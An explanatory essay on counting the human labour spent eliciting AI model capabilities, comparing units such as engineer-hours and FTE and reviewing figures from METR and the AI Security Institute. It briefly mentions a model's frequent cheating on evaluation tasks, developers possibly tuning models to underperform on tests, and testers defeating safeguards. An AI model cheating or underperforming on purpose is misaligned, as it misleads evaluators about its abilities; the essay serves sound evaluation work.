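# Engineer-hours and person-time as a measure of the effort spent eliciting AI capabilities

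## What person-time measures in an AI evaluation

Person-time measures labour as the number of people who work on something multiplied by the time each spends on it. Software companies use it to price projects, and statistics offices use it to count research staff. People who test AI models use it to report how much human work they put into getting a model to perform well before they recorded its score.

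That work is called elicitation, and it covers whatever people do after a model's main training to bring out what the model can do. A language model on its own turns text into more text. To have it repair a program or look something up on a website, people have to build a scaffold around it, which is a program that gives the model instructions, lets it use tools such as a command line, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The model and its scaffold together are called an agent. Besides scaffolds, the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Fine-tuning, a much smaller round of additional training, also counts. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced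 models, describes elicitation as part science and part craft.

### A better score from an unchanged model

The elicitation guidelines of ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, give a simple example in which the agent's code formats the prompt wrongly and cuts off part of the task instructions. As a result, the model does the wrong thing and the scoring program records a failure.

The guidelines give no numbers for this case, so the ones here are invented. An agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 30. An engineer reads the failed runs, notices that the instructions are cut off mid-sentence on the longest tasks, fixes the code and reruns all 100 tasks. The agent now completes 42. The repair took two hours and did not change the model.

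The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtained and the score they would have obtained with more or better elicitation. It was at least 12 points before the repair, and its size is now unknown because there may be a second bug, or a prompt that would solve another five tasks. ARC Evals wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, but concedes that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one with a large gain within a week. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, METR regards its own published results as reasonable lower bounds.

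An engineer who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes particular tasks will eventually overfit it to those tasks. Evaluators therefore improve the agent on development tasks and use separate test tasks only for the score. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) followed this approach for their shortest tasks, which they wrote before seeing any AI attempt them, and developed the prompt on a separate set. However, the ARC Evals guidelines let evaluators repair "spurious" failures, such as the cut-off instructions, on test tasks too. ARC Evals called its guidelines informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it wrote them.

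### Why testers report their effort

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The less effort the testers made, the more likely the second explanation is.

Let *m* be the chance that the testers' setup misses an ability the model has. A model without the ability scores low almost every time, while a model with it scores low with probability *m*. A low score therefore multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by about 1/*m*. If the testers spend an afternoon on a first prompt and *m* is 0.8, the odds go up by only a quarter. If they keep working until *m* falls to 0.1, the odds go up tenfold. Nobody knows *m* in practice, but evaluators can record the hours spent on elicitation, which give a rough indication of it.

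High scores need less of this support, because an agent that completes a task has shown that it can, unless it had memorised the solution or the scoring program made a mistake.

The possible error is considerable. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, cites METR's finding that on certain agent tasks differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. It concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* points out that if one team tests model A with its best scaffold and another team tests model B with a different one, the gap between the scores reflects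 differences in both the models and the scaffolds.

Evaluators have a further reason to report effort when they test for a dangerous ability, because the people they worry about can do elicitation too. ARC Evals mentions thieves who fine-tune a stolen model and the many users of a widely deployed one, who will together try a great many prompts. It adds that a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping the underlying skill, which active elicitation makes harder. In all these cases, the testers' effort needs to be compared with the effort that somebody else could make. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that the resources spent on elicitation should be extrapolated to those of the relevant threat actors. The reviewers gave that passage 75% and asked for more detail on what those resources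 are. The extrapolation also requires a figure for the testers' own effort.

### Units and conversions

Person-time measures human work. Effort can also be measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), money or the number of attempts, and these measures can change separately. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave agents larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers, but kept to a single scaffold, so computation increased with little further design work by people.

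Three engineers working full-time for four weeks put in 12 engineer-weeks, or 480 engineer-hours at 40 hours a week. One engineer working for 12 weeks puts in the same amount, as do six working for two. Some evaluators write "dev-hour" instead of "engineer-hour". The unit counts work regardless of job title, so a biologist who spends an eight-hour day rewriting prompts for a biology test adds eight engineer-hours. At 40 hours a week, METR's figure of two to three engineer-weeks would be 80 to 120 engineer-hours.

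Months are less dependable because sources convert them to hours differently. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which describes a widely known model for estimating software costs, sets the person-month at a nominal 152 hours, excluding holidays, vacations and weekends. Users may change this value, and the manual gives the example of 160 hours, which lowers an estimate in person-months by about 5%. Kwa and colleagues use 167 working hours. "Three person-months" can therefore mean 456, 480 or 501 hours, a range of more than one engineer's working week.

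The full-time equivalent, or FTE, causes larger misunderstandings because it is a ratio. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international handbook for statistics on research and development, divides the hours that people actually spent on research in some period by the hours conventionally worked in that period:

FTE = hours spent on the activity ÷ hours of a full-time post over the same period

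An employee who spends 30% of a full-time year on research counts as 0.3 FTE, and one who spends 40% of her time on it for half the year counts as 0.2. The usual period is a calendar year, and the manual equates 0.1 FTE with about 20 working days, which implies a year of about 200. The three engineers from the example work 60 days between them, which is 0.3 FTE over a year or 3 FTE over the four weeks of the project. Both figures are correct and differ only because they use different periods as the denominator.

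The OECD also caps each person at one FTE per year. That is sensible for national statistics, which are meant to compare countries, but it means that an engineer who works 60-hour weeks all year counts the same as one who works 40-hour weeks. The hours in a full-time job also vary by country and sector.

| Unit | Length assumed | 480 hours comes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer-week | 40 hours | 12 |
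| Person-month, nominal value of the USC Center for Software Engineering | 152 hours | 3.16 |
| Person-month, the same manual's alternative | 160 hours | 3.00 |
| Work month, Kwa and colleagues | 167 hours | 2.87 |
| FTE over the four-week project | 160 hours | 3.0 |
| FTE over a year, from the OECD | about 200 days of 8 hours | 0.3 |

A 10% disagreement about the length of a month hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether somebody tried for a day or a month. But an FTE figure that omits the period it covers can mislead badly.

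### Other figures in hours

Evaluation reports contain several other quantities in hours and weeks, and it is easy to take one of them for effort.

The best known is the length of a task. METR rates each task in its suite by "human time", which is how long a skilled professional takes to complete it; the suite now has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). A model's time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it completes with 50% probability. Kwa and colleagues find it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

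p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. The estimated horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, is about 110 minutes.

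Those 110 minutes measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent ran or how long anyone spent building it. The figure also depends on who does the tasks. In one case from the METR paper, a programmer who maintained the code fixed a fault in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81. People made more than 800 timed attempts for the study, which took 2,529 hours in total, but this labour went into measuring the tasks. An evaluator who counted it as elicitation effort would add 63 engineer-weeks that did not raise any agent's score.

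The access window is the calendar period in which an evaluator can use a model, often before its release. If a developer grants three weeks, one engineer working half-time puts in 1.5 engineer-weeks, while a team of six working full-time puts in 18. Reporting only the length of access would not show this twelvefold difference in effort. Some of the work may also fall outside the window, if the team builds its scaffold on an older model beforehand. Software planners also distinguish effort from schedule. The USC Center for Software Engineering gives the example of a project that needs 50 person-months of work and lasts 11 months, which averages between four and five people.

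Some evaluations report the time taken to reach a result. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release, reports that the time the Institute's testers needed to defeat a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. This kind of figure measures how well the safeguards resisted, and it counts time only until the testers succeed. It may also be elapsed time, in which case four people who succeed after three hours have spent up to 12 person-hours. A team that works for 200 hours without success can report those hours as effort, but it has no time to a result.

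## Figures that evaluators have reported

Published figures for the labour behind an evaluation tend to be brief and approximate. In METR's time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues reported spending two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models. In 2024, METR compared agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and mentioned a day or two of work on one of them. METR's *Resources*, a collection of test materials and guidelines from the same year, estimates how long its elicitation procedure should take.

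Other documents give calendar time instead of person-time. METR dated each step of its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period before its release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute), gives planned durations for different levels of testing. METR's 2026 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives neither person-time nor calendar time.

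| Source | Model | Figure as worded | Kind of figure | Not stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "around 2-3 engineer weeks" each | Labour | Activities, number of people, method of counting |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | All others in the study | "at most minor changes" | Labour, without a number | Hours |
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 base model | "a day or two of effort" | Labour | Number of people |
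| METR, 2024 | Any | "a small team within a month" | Planned labour | Size of the team, time to set up |
| METR, November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "took place over two weeks" | Access window | Number of people, hours |
| US AISI and UK AISI, December 2024 | o1 | "a limited period of access" | Access window | Length of the period |
| UK AISI | Any | "1-2 weeks" for standard tests | Planned calendar time | Number of people |
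| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Neither | Dates, number of people, hours |

Of these, only METR's engineer-weeks convert into hours without a guess about how many people took part.

### METR's two to three engineer-weeks

METR's figure for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet together comes to 160 to 240 hours. The word "around" and the width of the range suggest that METR estimated the figure afterwards, though it may have had records. Kwa and colleagues reported other quantities more exactly. They totalled the time people spent attempting the tasks, to the hour, because those times were data for the study. They also estimated that running the models took roughly 50,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip common in AI data centres. They mention the elicitation labour in one sentence of their discussion of limitations.

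They call the work "iterative development" and don't break it down further. It may have been mostly reading failed runs, writing code, or waiting for tests to finish. They also don't give the number of people, and three engineers may notice faults that one would miss in the same number of hours.

The paper's appendix describes some of what the engineers built. Most models ran in a basic scaffold called modular-public, in which the model writes one command at a time. METR used another scaffold, Triframe, for o1 because o1 and its predecessor, o1-preview, seemed to struggle with tools and with reacting to feedback. In Triframe, the model writes a plan, then three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It scores each of the six commands twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest average. Kwa and colleagues don't say how much of the time went into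 writing Triframe and how much into finding out that o1 needed it.

Kwa and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that all models other than o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most, but their appendix lists o1-preview with its own scaffold, Duet. They describe the scaffolds for o1-preview and o1 as only slightly different from the basic one, which may explain this minor inconsistency. If the engineers reused work on Duet for Triframe, the two to three weeks given for o1 may or may not include those hours. The appendix's table of scaffolds also omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini, which were among the newest models in the study.

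The figure of two to three engineer-weeks applies only to the 2025 paper, not to later models on METR's chart, such as Claude Opus 4.5. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons with a larger set of tasks. It attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and to a small extent to new evaluation infrastructure.

### METR's figures from 2024

METR spent a day or two trying to improve an agent built from the GPT-4 base model, the version that existed before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. It had made the agent by putting a short demonstration of agent behaviour into the model's prompt. The agent still performed poorly, and METR thought more work would probably help. The time spent comes to 8 to 16 engineer-hours if one engineer did all the work in eight-hour days.

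METR gave no such figure for its much larger effort on agents built from the finished GPT-4, which it called "nontrivial". It wrote four scaffolds of increasing complexity for these agents, roughly following its own progress over the previous year. In the most complex one, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Producing those ratings would have taken about 75 hours at an assumed 30 seconds each, or about 300 hours at two minutes each. The study's only labour figure therefore covers an agent that received little work, and it would be far too low as an estimate of the effort behind the whole study.

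In a planning estimate in *Resources*, METR hoped that a small team could reach its recommended level of elicitation within a month, once the team had its equipment set up and some experience with such evaluations. In a month of 167 working hours, two people working full-time on this would put in 334 hours, and five would put in 835. That is roughly three to ten times the labour that Kwa and colleagues later reported for a single model.

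This comparison is loose because METR doesn't say how many people make up a small team. METR's procedure also has evaluators detect and correct failures during the test itself, which it warned could take a lot of labour, whereas Kwa and colleagues developed their agents on separate tasks. Still, even the models that METR elicited best in 2025 probably received less work than it had recommended a year earlier.

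### Access windows

METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second version on 7 November. On 11 November, METR learned that the second version was final. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The results in the published report all date from after the bug warning, except in passages about the early version.

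The period from 4 to 14 November has nine working days. One engineer working full-time would have worked 72 hours in that period, and a team of six would have worked 432. The final measurements could have taken even less labour, because METR had only two days between the warning and the preliminary report.

The window doesn't give an upper limit on the effort either, because some of the work came earlier. METR tested the model in its own standard scaffold and, for comparison, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one with "autocompaction", which condenses the agent's history when it becomes too long. Both alternatives seemed to perform worse, but METR noted that the simple scaffold had gone through much less iteration than its own. Much of the iteration on METR's scaffold presumably took place before 4 November, on other models.

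METR also relied on elicitation by OpenAI. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. If it was, METR had less reason to fear that its own few hours of work had missed something important. But the assurance covers only what OpenAI knew, and METR's report includes no figure for the labour OpenAI spent gaining that knowledge.

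For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed the kinds of access it had, including the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, but gave no dates or hours of work. The many figures in hours in its report are all estimates of the model's time horizon. METR estimated about 11.3 hours when it counted the model's frequent cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. It considers neither number robust. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so further work on those prompts might have changed the result considerably.

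US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the work of their joint test in more detail than METR's sentence about engineer-weeks, but does not say how long it took. Staff ran the evaluations on development tasks, checked the results for problems, and adjusted the prompts and environments before running the full set. Some faults remained, so staff went back to the development tasks to make those faults rarer, then ran the full set again. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the institutes addressed with new prompts and simple ways of recovering from errors. The report describes the testers as engineers, scientists and subject specialists.

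The institutes expected users to discover further techniques that improve o1's performance, and said that a longer evaluation with more resources and more agent designs could reach clearer conclusions. UK AISI tried only one type of agent in its cybersecurity tests and, because time was limited, declined to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also uses the phrase "limited period". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR spoke of a "relatively short time" with o3 and o4-mini. These phrases are useful warnings, but they could describe either three days or three weeks.

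Some evaluations do not depend on a developer's timetable. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced three of them, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement. Evaluators who test a model after its release can decide when to stop, so even if the start and end dates were known, they would be a poor guide to the labour involved.

UK AISI plans its tests in calendar time too. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are concerning or surprising, the institute moves on to standard tests, which include manual elicitation tailored to the model and also take one to two weeks. The most extensive tests, with full teams of expert testers and sometimes studies of how much a model helps people, can take several weeks. The first two levels can therefore take equally long, even though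 the first is mostly automated and the second involves much manual work. UK AISI called this scheme a work in progress and an ideal.

The AI Security Institute has since standardised how its researchers conduct elicitation experiments. In its published summary of the protocol, it asks for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and reports of negative as well as positive results, but doesn't mention hours of labour. The "two months" in that summary is the time staff spent standardising their practices, not the effort spent on any model.

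### Uneven effort in comparisons between models

METR did not treat all the models charted in its time-horizon paper alike. Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of 39 minutes for o1 and 29 minutes for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on o1 and ran it in the Triframe scaffold, which produces six candidate commands for every one it executes. The upgraded Sonnet ran in modular-public, which produces one. Some of the ten-minute difference may therefore come from the scaffold, and the paper doesn't separate the scaffold's effect from the difference between the models.

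The upgraded Sonnet may still have benefited from METR's engineers' earlier work. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet also ran in modular-public, so any improvements they made to the scaffold for that model would have been available to its successor. An evaluator can need only "minor changes" for one model because it spent weeks working on a similar one. A report of "minor changes" is less reassuring for a model that behaves differently from those the engineers had in mind, as o1-preview and o1 did.

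The chart is mainly meant to show a trend, so it matters whether the elicitation gap changes over time. If testers elicited only half of every model's true horizon, all the points would be too low by the same factor and the trend would keep its slope. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to a horizon of one working month 4.8 years after o1's release. They calculate that an error of a factor of two in o1's horizon would move that date by only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

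If evaluators put more effort into elicitation over the years, the increase would look like progress in the models. Suppose evaluators elicited half of models' true time horizon in 2023 and all of it in 2025, and that the true horizon doubled every 207 days, which is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. In two years, the true horizon would double about 3.5 times, but the measured horizon would double about 4.5 times, or once every 161 days. The extra doubling would come from the evaluators' added effort.

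It isn't clear whether this error makes the line in METR's chart too steep or too flat. The two models that received the most work came out in June and December 2024, late in a series that begins in 2019, which would make the line too steep. But o3 came out later and, according to METR, received minor changes at most. If more work would have raised o3's time horizon, the line is too flat at that end.

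The effect is probably modest over the whole series. The horizon doubled almost twelve times between GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes, so a mismatch that changed it by one doubling would account for less than a tenth of the doublings. The mismatch could matter much more for the apparent acceleration in 2024 and 2025. METR had only seven leading models from that period and already had low confidence in the trend.

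The published error bars don't account for differences in elicitation effort. METR calculated its 95% confidence interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, by resampling task families, tasks and runs, with the scaffolds and the engineering work behind them unchanged. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together, but two weeks of work on one model's scaffold may raise only that model's horizon. US AISI and UK AISI caution that their error bars do not reflect how results might change with different agents.

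In its 2024 study, METR put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents and largely transferred the same techniques to GPT-3.5. It noted that equal effort might have improved the GPT-3.5 agents and narrowed the gap between the two. METR spent a day or two on the GPT-4 base model, and a better prompt for that model would likewise have reduced the 26-point gain that METR attributed to OpenAI's later training.

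UK AISI deliberately plans for uneven effort, following up surprising results from quick tests with more elaborate ones. For example, two models that would both score 40% with good elicitation might score 32% and 28% in the automated tests. If any score above 30% triggers the next level of testing, the first model gets two weeks of tailored elicitation and reaches 40%, while the second stays at 28%. The gap grows from 4 points to 12, and the conclusion that the second model is less capable rests on less elicitation work.

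UK AISI regards how much tailored elicitation each model should get as a key question, both for comparing systems and for its confidence about the limits of their abilities. Equal effort would make the comparisons fairer but leave less time for the model that most concerned the institute.

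## Deciding which work counts as elicitation

Kwa and colleagues didn't say which activities their two to three engineer-weeks covered, and that choice can change the figure severalfold. Suppose three engineers spend four weeks evaluating one model. Their employer pays them for 480 hours, and they log 400 hours on the evaluation. They could honestly report anything from 110 to 480 hours, depending on which activities they count.

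### From the first environment to the final report

The engineers first spend 90 hours building environments, which are the virtual machines, files and software in which the agent attempts its tasks. Most evaluators would leave these hours out, since every model uses the same environments and building them doesn't improve one model's performance. These hours could also far exceed all the others. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, the software company Cognition's announcement of a coding benchmark, experienced open-source developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Ten such tasks would take as long as the whole invented project. But some of this work does count as elicitation, because it is meant to improve the agent's performance. In its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, for instance, METR expects the people doing elicitation to write additional development tasks.

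The next 50 hours go into fixing tasks and scoring. A task may lack a file the agent needs, or the scoring program may reject correct answers. These repairs also apply to every model, and some lower scores by removing points that a model earned without doing the work. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it changed 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or agents could easily earn such points.

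Repairing faulty tasks can reveal a lot of ability, which is the case for counting it as elicitation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They found faults in 25. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 agents, the average share of tasks completed in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks.

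The agents averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, partly because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. Still, an evaluator who trusted the original score would have badly underestimated these agents. Kirgis and colleagues call the agents' ability "under-elicited", although the fault lay in the tasks and nobody had to improve an agent to correct it.

Fixing the agent's own code takes 40 hours. These hours are easier to count as elicitation because they are spent on the agent and bring out ability the model already had. But the fix only gives the engineers the agent they meant to build. A more careful engineer would have written the code correctly the first time and logged fewer hours for the same result.

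Everyone agrees that the 110 hours the team spends on prompts, tools and the scaffold count as elicitation. The only difficulty is that some changes take almost no labour. For example, an evaluator can spend a minute changing one setting to make a model reason for longer, which may considerably raise both the score and the computing bill.

Fine-tuning would normally count as elicitation too, though the invented team does none. METR asks evaluators in its elicitation guidelines to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal independently. It also warns them not to train the model on solutions to the test tasks, because the model would learn the answers. It is harder to decide whether to count hours spent on training data that only resembles the test tasks. Evaluators also need to count the hours of people who write or rate training examples. By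 the estimate given earlier, the ratings METR collected for its 2024 scaffold took between 75 and 300 hours, so leaving out the raters could hide most of the labour.

The team spends 50 hours reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did in each run, to find out why it failed. Engineers learn what to change from this reading, so it seems odd to count a new prompt but not the reading that suggested it. People also read transcripts to check the test itself. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes reading transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, to check whether the evaluation had worked as intended. An engineer who opens a failed run usually doesn't know whether the cause is a broken task, a bad prompt or a limit of the model, and so can't say beforehand which purpose the reading will serve.

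Supervising runs takes 40 hours. Engineers have to start the runs, watch for crashes and restart any that stopped for reasons unrelated to the agent, because counting those as failures would make the score too low. But the hours depend mainly on the number of runs and the reliability of the computers, so they are a poor measure of how hard anyone tried to improve the agent.

Final scoring and writing take the last 20 hours. Of the two, only scoring can change a score. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the results page of a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better with a new scaffold, especially after the maintainers corrected a few grading errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved. The writing also overlaps with diagnosis, because METR wants the final report to explain why the agent fell short in each imperfect test run,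 and someone has to read those runs to do that.

### Debugging and METR's three classes of failure

Debugging is the hardest activity to classify because a quick repair can matter more than weeks of work on prompts. Kirgis and colleagues collected several cases. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of METR's tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On a cybersecurity test, researchers improved performance by 10% by installing Python packages missing from the default scaffold. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI found that better scaffolds improved leading models' performance by as much as 20% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Kirgis and colleagues don't report how much labour any of these changes took, but installing the packages probably didn't take long.

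Official guidance does not settle which work counts as elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, has separate headings for elicitation, writing code, running evaluations and debugging. The UK belongs to the group, but its AI Security Institute lists "detecting and fixing egregious failures" as part of the craft of elicitation. The guide's categories also overlap. Its debugging section includes reading transcripts for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and refusals, all of which an engineer would often address by changing the prompt.

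METR's elicitation guidelines divide failures into three classes by how easily people can fix them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks and has little to do with the model's underlying ability. For example, an agent might submit an answer without checking it, even though it has plenty of tokens left in its budget. Evaluators should fix such failures even when they first appear in the final test.

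A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce these failures on the development tasks, but leave them uncorrected in the final test. In a tradeoff, a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully, but if the engineers tell it to hurry, it may make careless mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either treat a tradeoff as spurious, or work on it before the final test and accept whatever failures remain.

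METR classes every bug as spurious, whether it is in the agent, the task or the infrastructure. It treats one fault that only looks like a bug as a tradeoff. The agent's browsing tool fails to display an important part of a particular web page, and an engineer could add code for that page, but this might overfit the agent to the task.

METR applied these classes in its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. Reading the runs alone would have taken about 51 hours at an assumed 20 minutes per run, roughly what the invented team spends on diagnosis.

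METR then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model propose several next actions and chose the first one that avoided the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded, and three of the six that still failed got stuck repeating the same action. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, and METR had picked a mistake that was easy to patch. But the three stuck runs suggest that the time needed to fix one failure is a poor guide to the time needed to make the agent succeed.

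The failure classes help engineers decide what to fix, but they don't show which hours to report. Spurious failures include both crashed computers and ethical refusals, which may take fine-tuning to remove. METR also lets evaluators repair the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch the run and continue, or count the failure as a success. An evaluator might spend a day on the repair or a minute on the reclassification, with the same effect on the score.

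### Counting by aim or by effect

Evaluators could use an aim rule, which counts any work intended to raise this model's score. METR's GPT-4o report comes close to this rule when it defines elicitation as iteratively modifying an agent in an attempt to improve its performance. Evaluators could instead use an effect rule, which counts only work that raised the score. The effect rule includes a scoring fix that happened to raise the score and excludes a prompt that was meant to raise it but didn't.

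Applying both rules to the invented project requires a few more details. Suppose that, of the 50 hours on tasks and scoring, 30 went into fixing faults that made the agent fail unfairly and 20 into closing loopholes that gave it undeserved points. Of the 110 hours on prompts, tools and scaffold, the engineers spent 70 on ideas they tried and dropped. Of the 50 hours of diagnosis, 30 led to a change that helped, and of the 40 hours of supervision, 10 went into restarting crashed runs.

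| Activity in the invented project | Hours logged | Aim rule | Effect rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building environments | 90 | 0 | 0 or 90 |
| Fixing tasks and scoring | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Fixing agent code | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Prompts, tools and scaffold | 110 | 110 | 40 |
| Reading transcripts to diagnose failures | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Supervising runs | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Final scoring and writing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
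| Total | 400 | 200 | 150 or 240 |

The effect rule gives two totals because it is unclear whether work on environments counts as elicitation under it. Without environments there would be no score, and whether that counts as a lower score is a matter of taste.

Even when environments are left out and the totals look fairly close, only 110 hours count under both rules. Another 90 hours, spent on unsuccessful prompt work and diagnosis, count only under the aim rule, and 40 hours of task repairs and restarts count only under the effect rule.

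I think the unsuccessful hours are the strongest reason to prefer the aim rule.

If a model lacks an ability, every prompt fails, and an evaluator who counts by effect reports almost no hours after weeks of trying. The low score would then seem to reflect little work, even though the failed attempts are the best evidence that the model can't do the task. The effect rule also takes a lot of work to apply, since the engineers would have to remove each change and rerun the tasks. Even then, the changes may depend on each other. If the agent's code cuts off the end of every prompt, better advice placed there does nothing until somebody fixes the code, and the engineers could credit the improvement to either change.

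The aim rule is hard to apply because outsiders can't check what an engineer was aiming at, and the engineer may have had more than one aim. Repairs to tasks and scoring can seem neutral and still tend to raise the score, because people who look for faults mainly in failed runs will mostly find ones that made the score too low. Under METR's protocol, for example, evaluators read the runs in which the agent didn't get the maximum score. The aim rule also leaves out work that makes a low score more credible. A broken task can hide an ability just as a bad prompt can, and a reader who sees only the 200 hours won't know whether anybody checked for broken tasks.

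### Four totals for the same project

The engineers could report 110 hours if they count only prompts, tools and the scaffold, or 200 if they also count diagnosis and agent bugs, as the aim rule requires. The full log totals 400 hours. The payroll totals 480, which includes 80 hours of meetings, email, sick leave and other time that nobody logged against the evaluation.

In 40-hour weeks, these totals come to 2.75, 5, 10 and 12 engineer-weeks. The smallest would fit METR's wording of "around 2-3 engineer weeks", even though the employer paid for 12. METR's published sentence is therefore compatible with very different amounts of work, though this doesn't mean that METR counted narrowly.

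Each total has a legitimate use. Paid hours are the easiest to verify and the most useful to anyone budgeting for a similar evaluation. They are the worst measure of how hard the team tried to improve the agent, because meetings and unreliable computers increase them. The 110 hours exclude that time, but they also exclude the reading the engineers needed to avoid guessing at what to change.

### Work shared by several models

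Suppose the same team spent 140 hours on the environments, tasks and scoring for its first evaluation, then reuses them to test three more models that year. It has to decide where to count those hours.

If the engineers record all 140 hours under the first model, their figures correctly show when they did the work. But the first model then seems to have received far more attention than the other three, even though all four attempted the same repaired tasks.

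Dividing the hours equally, at 35 per model, makes sense for sharing costs between four clients, but not for judging how well the team tested each model. The team doesn't know in advance how many models it will test, so it would report 140 hours for the first model, then have to revise that to 70 after the second and 35 after the fourth. Division also understates the benefit of the work, because a repaired task is no less useful for testing one model when three others attempt it too.

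The team can avoid both problems by stating the 140 hours separately, as work that all four models shared. It can do the same for work on an agent that it reuses across models. METR, for example, derived all the agents in its GPT-4o report from essentially the same simple scaffold, with minor modifications. If the invented team spends 15 hours adapting its existing agent to the second model, it could report those hours separately from the 200 it spent on the agent earlier, and name the model that the earlier work was for. Readers can then judge whether the two models are similar enough for that work to carry over. Reporting only 15 hours would make the testing look careless, while reporting 215 would overstate the effort spent on the second model, because the engineers spent the first 200 studying another model's failures.

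### Reporting hours by activity

A breakdown of hours by activity is more useful to readers than a total based on any single definition of elicitation. A reader judging a low score can add up the hours spent on the agent, including failed attempts, and check whether anyone looked for broken tasks. A reader planning a budget can use the whole log. A total of 200 hours alone wouldn't give either reader these details. Evaluators should also name the few repairs that changed the score most, because readers could easily overlook a two-hour fix in a table of hours.

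If each of the three engineers spends five minutes a day on a breakdown for 20 working days, it takes five hours in total, or about 1% of their paid time. That seems acceptable, though with frequent interruptions they could lose more working time than they spend on the breakdown itself.

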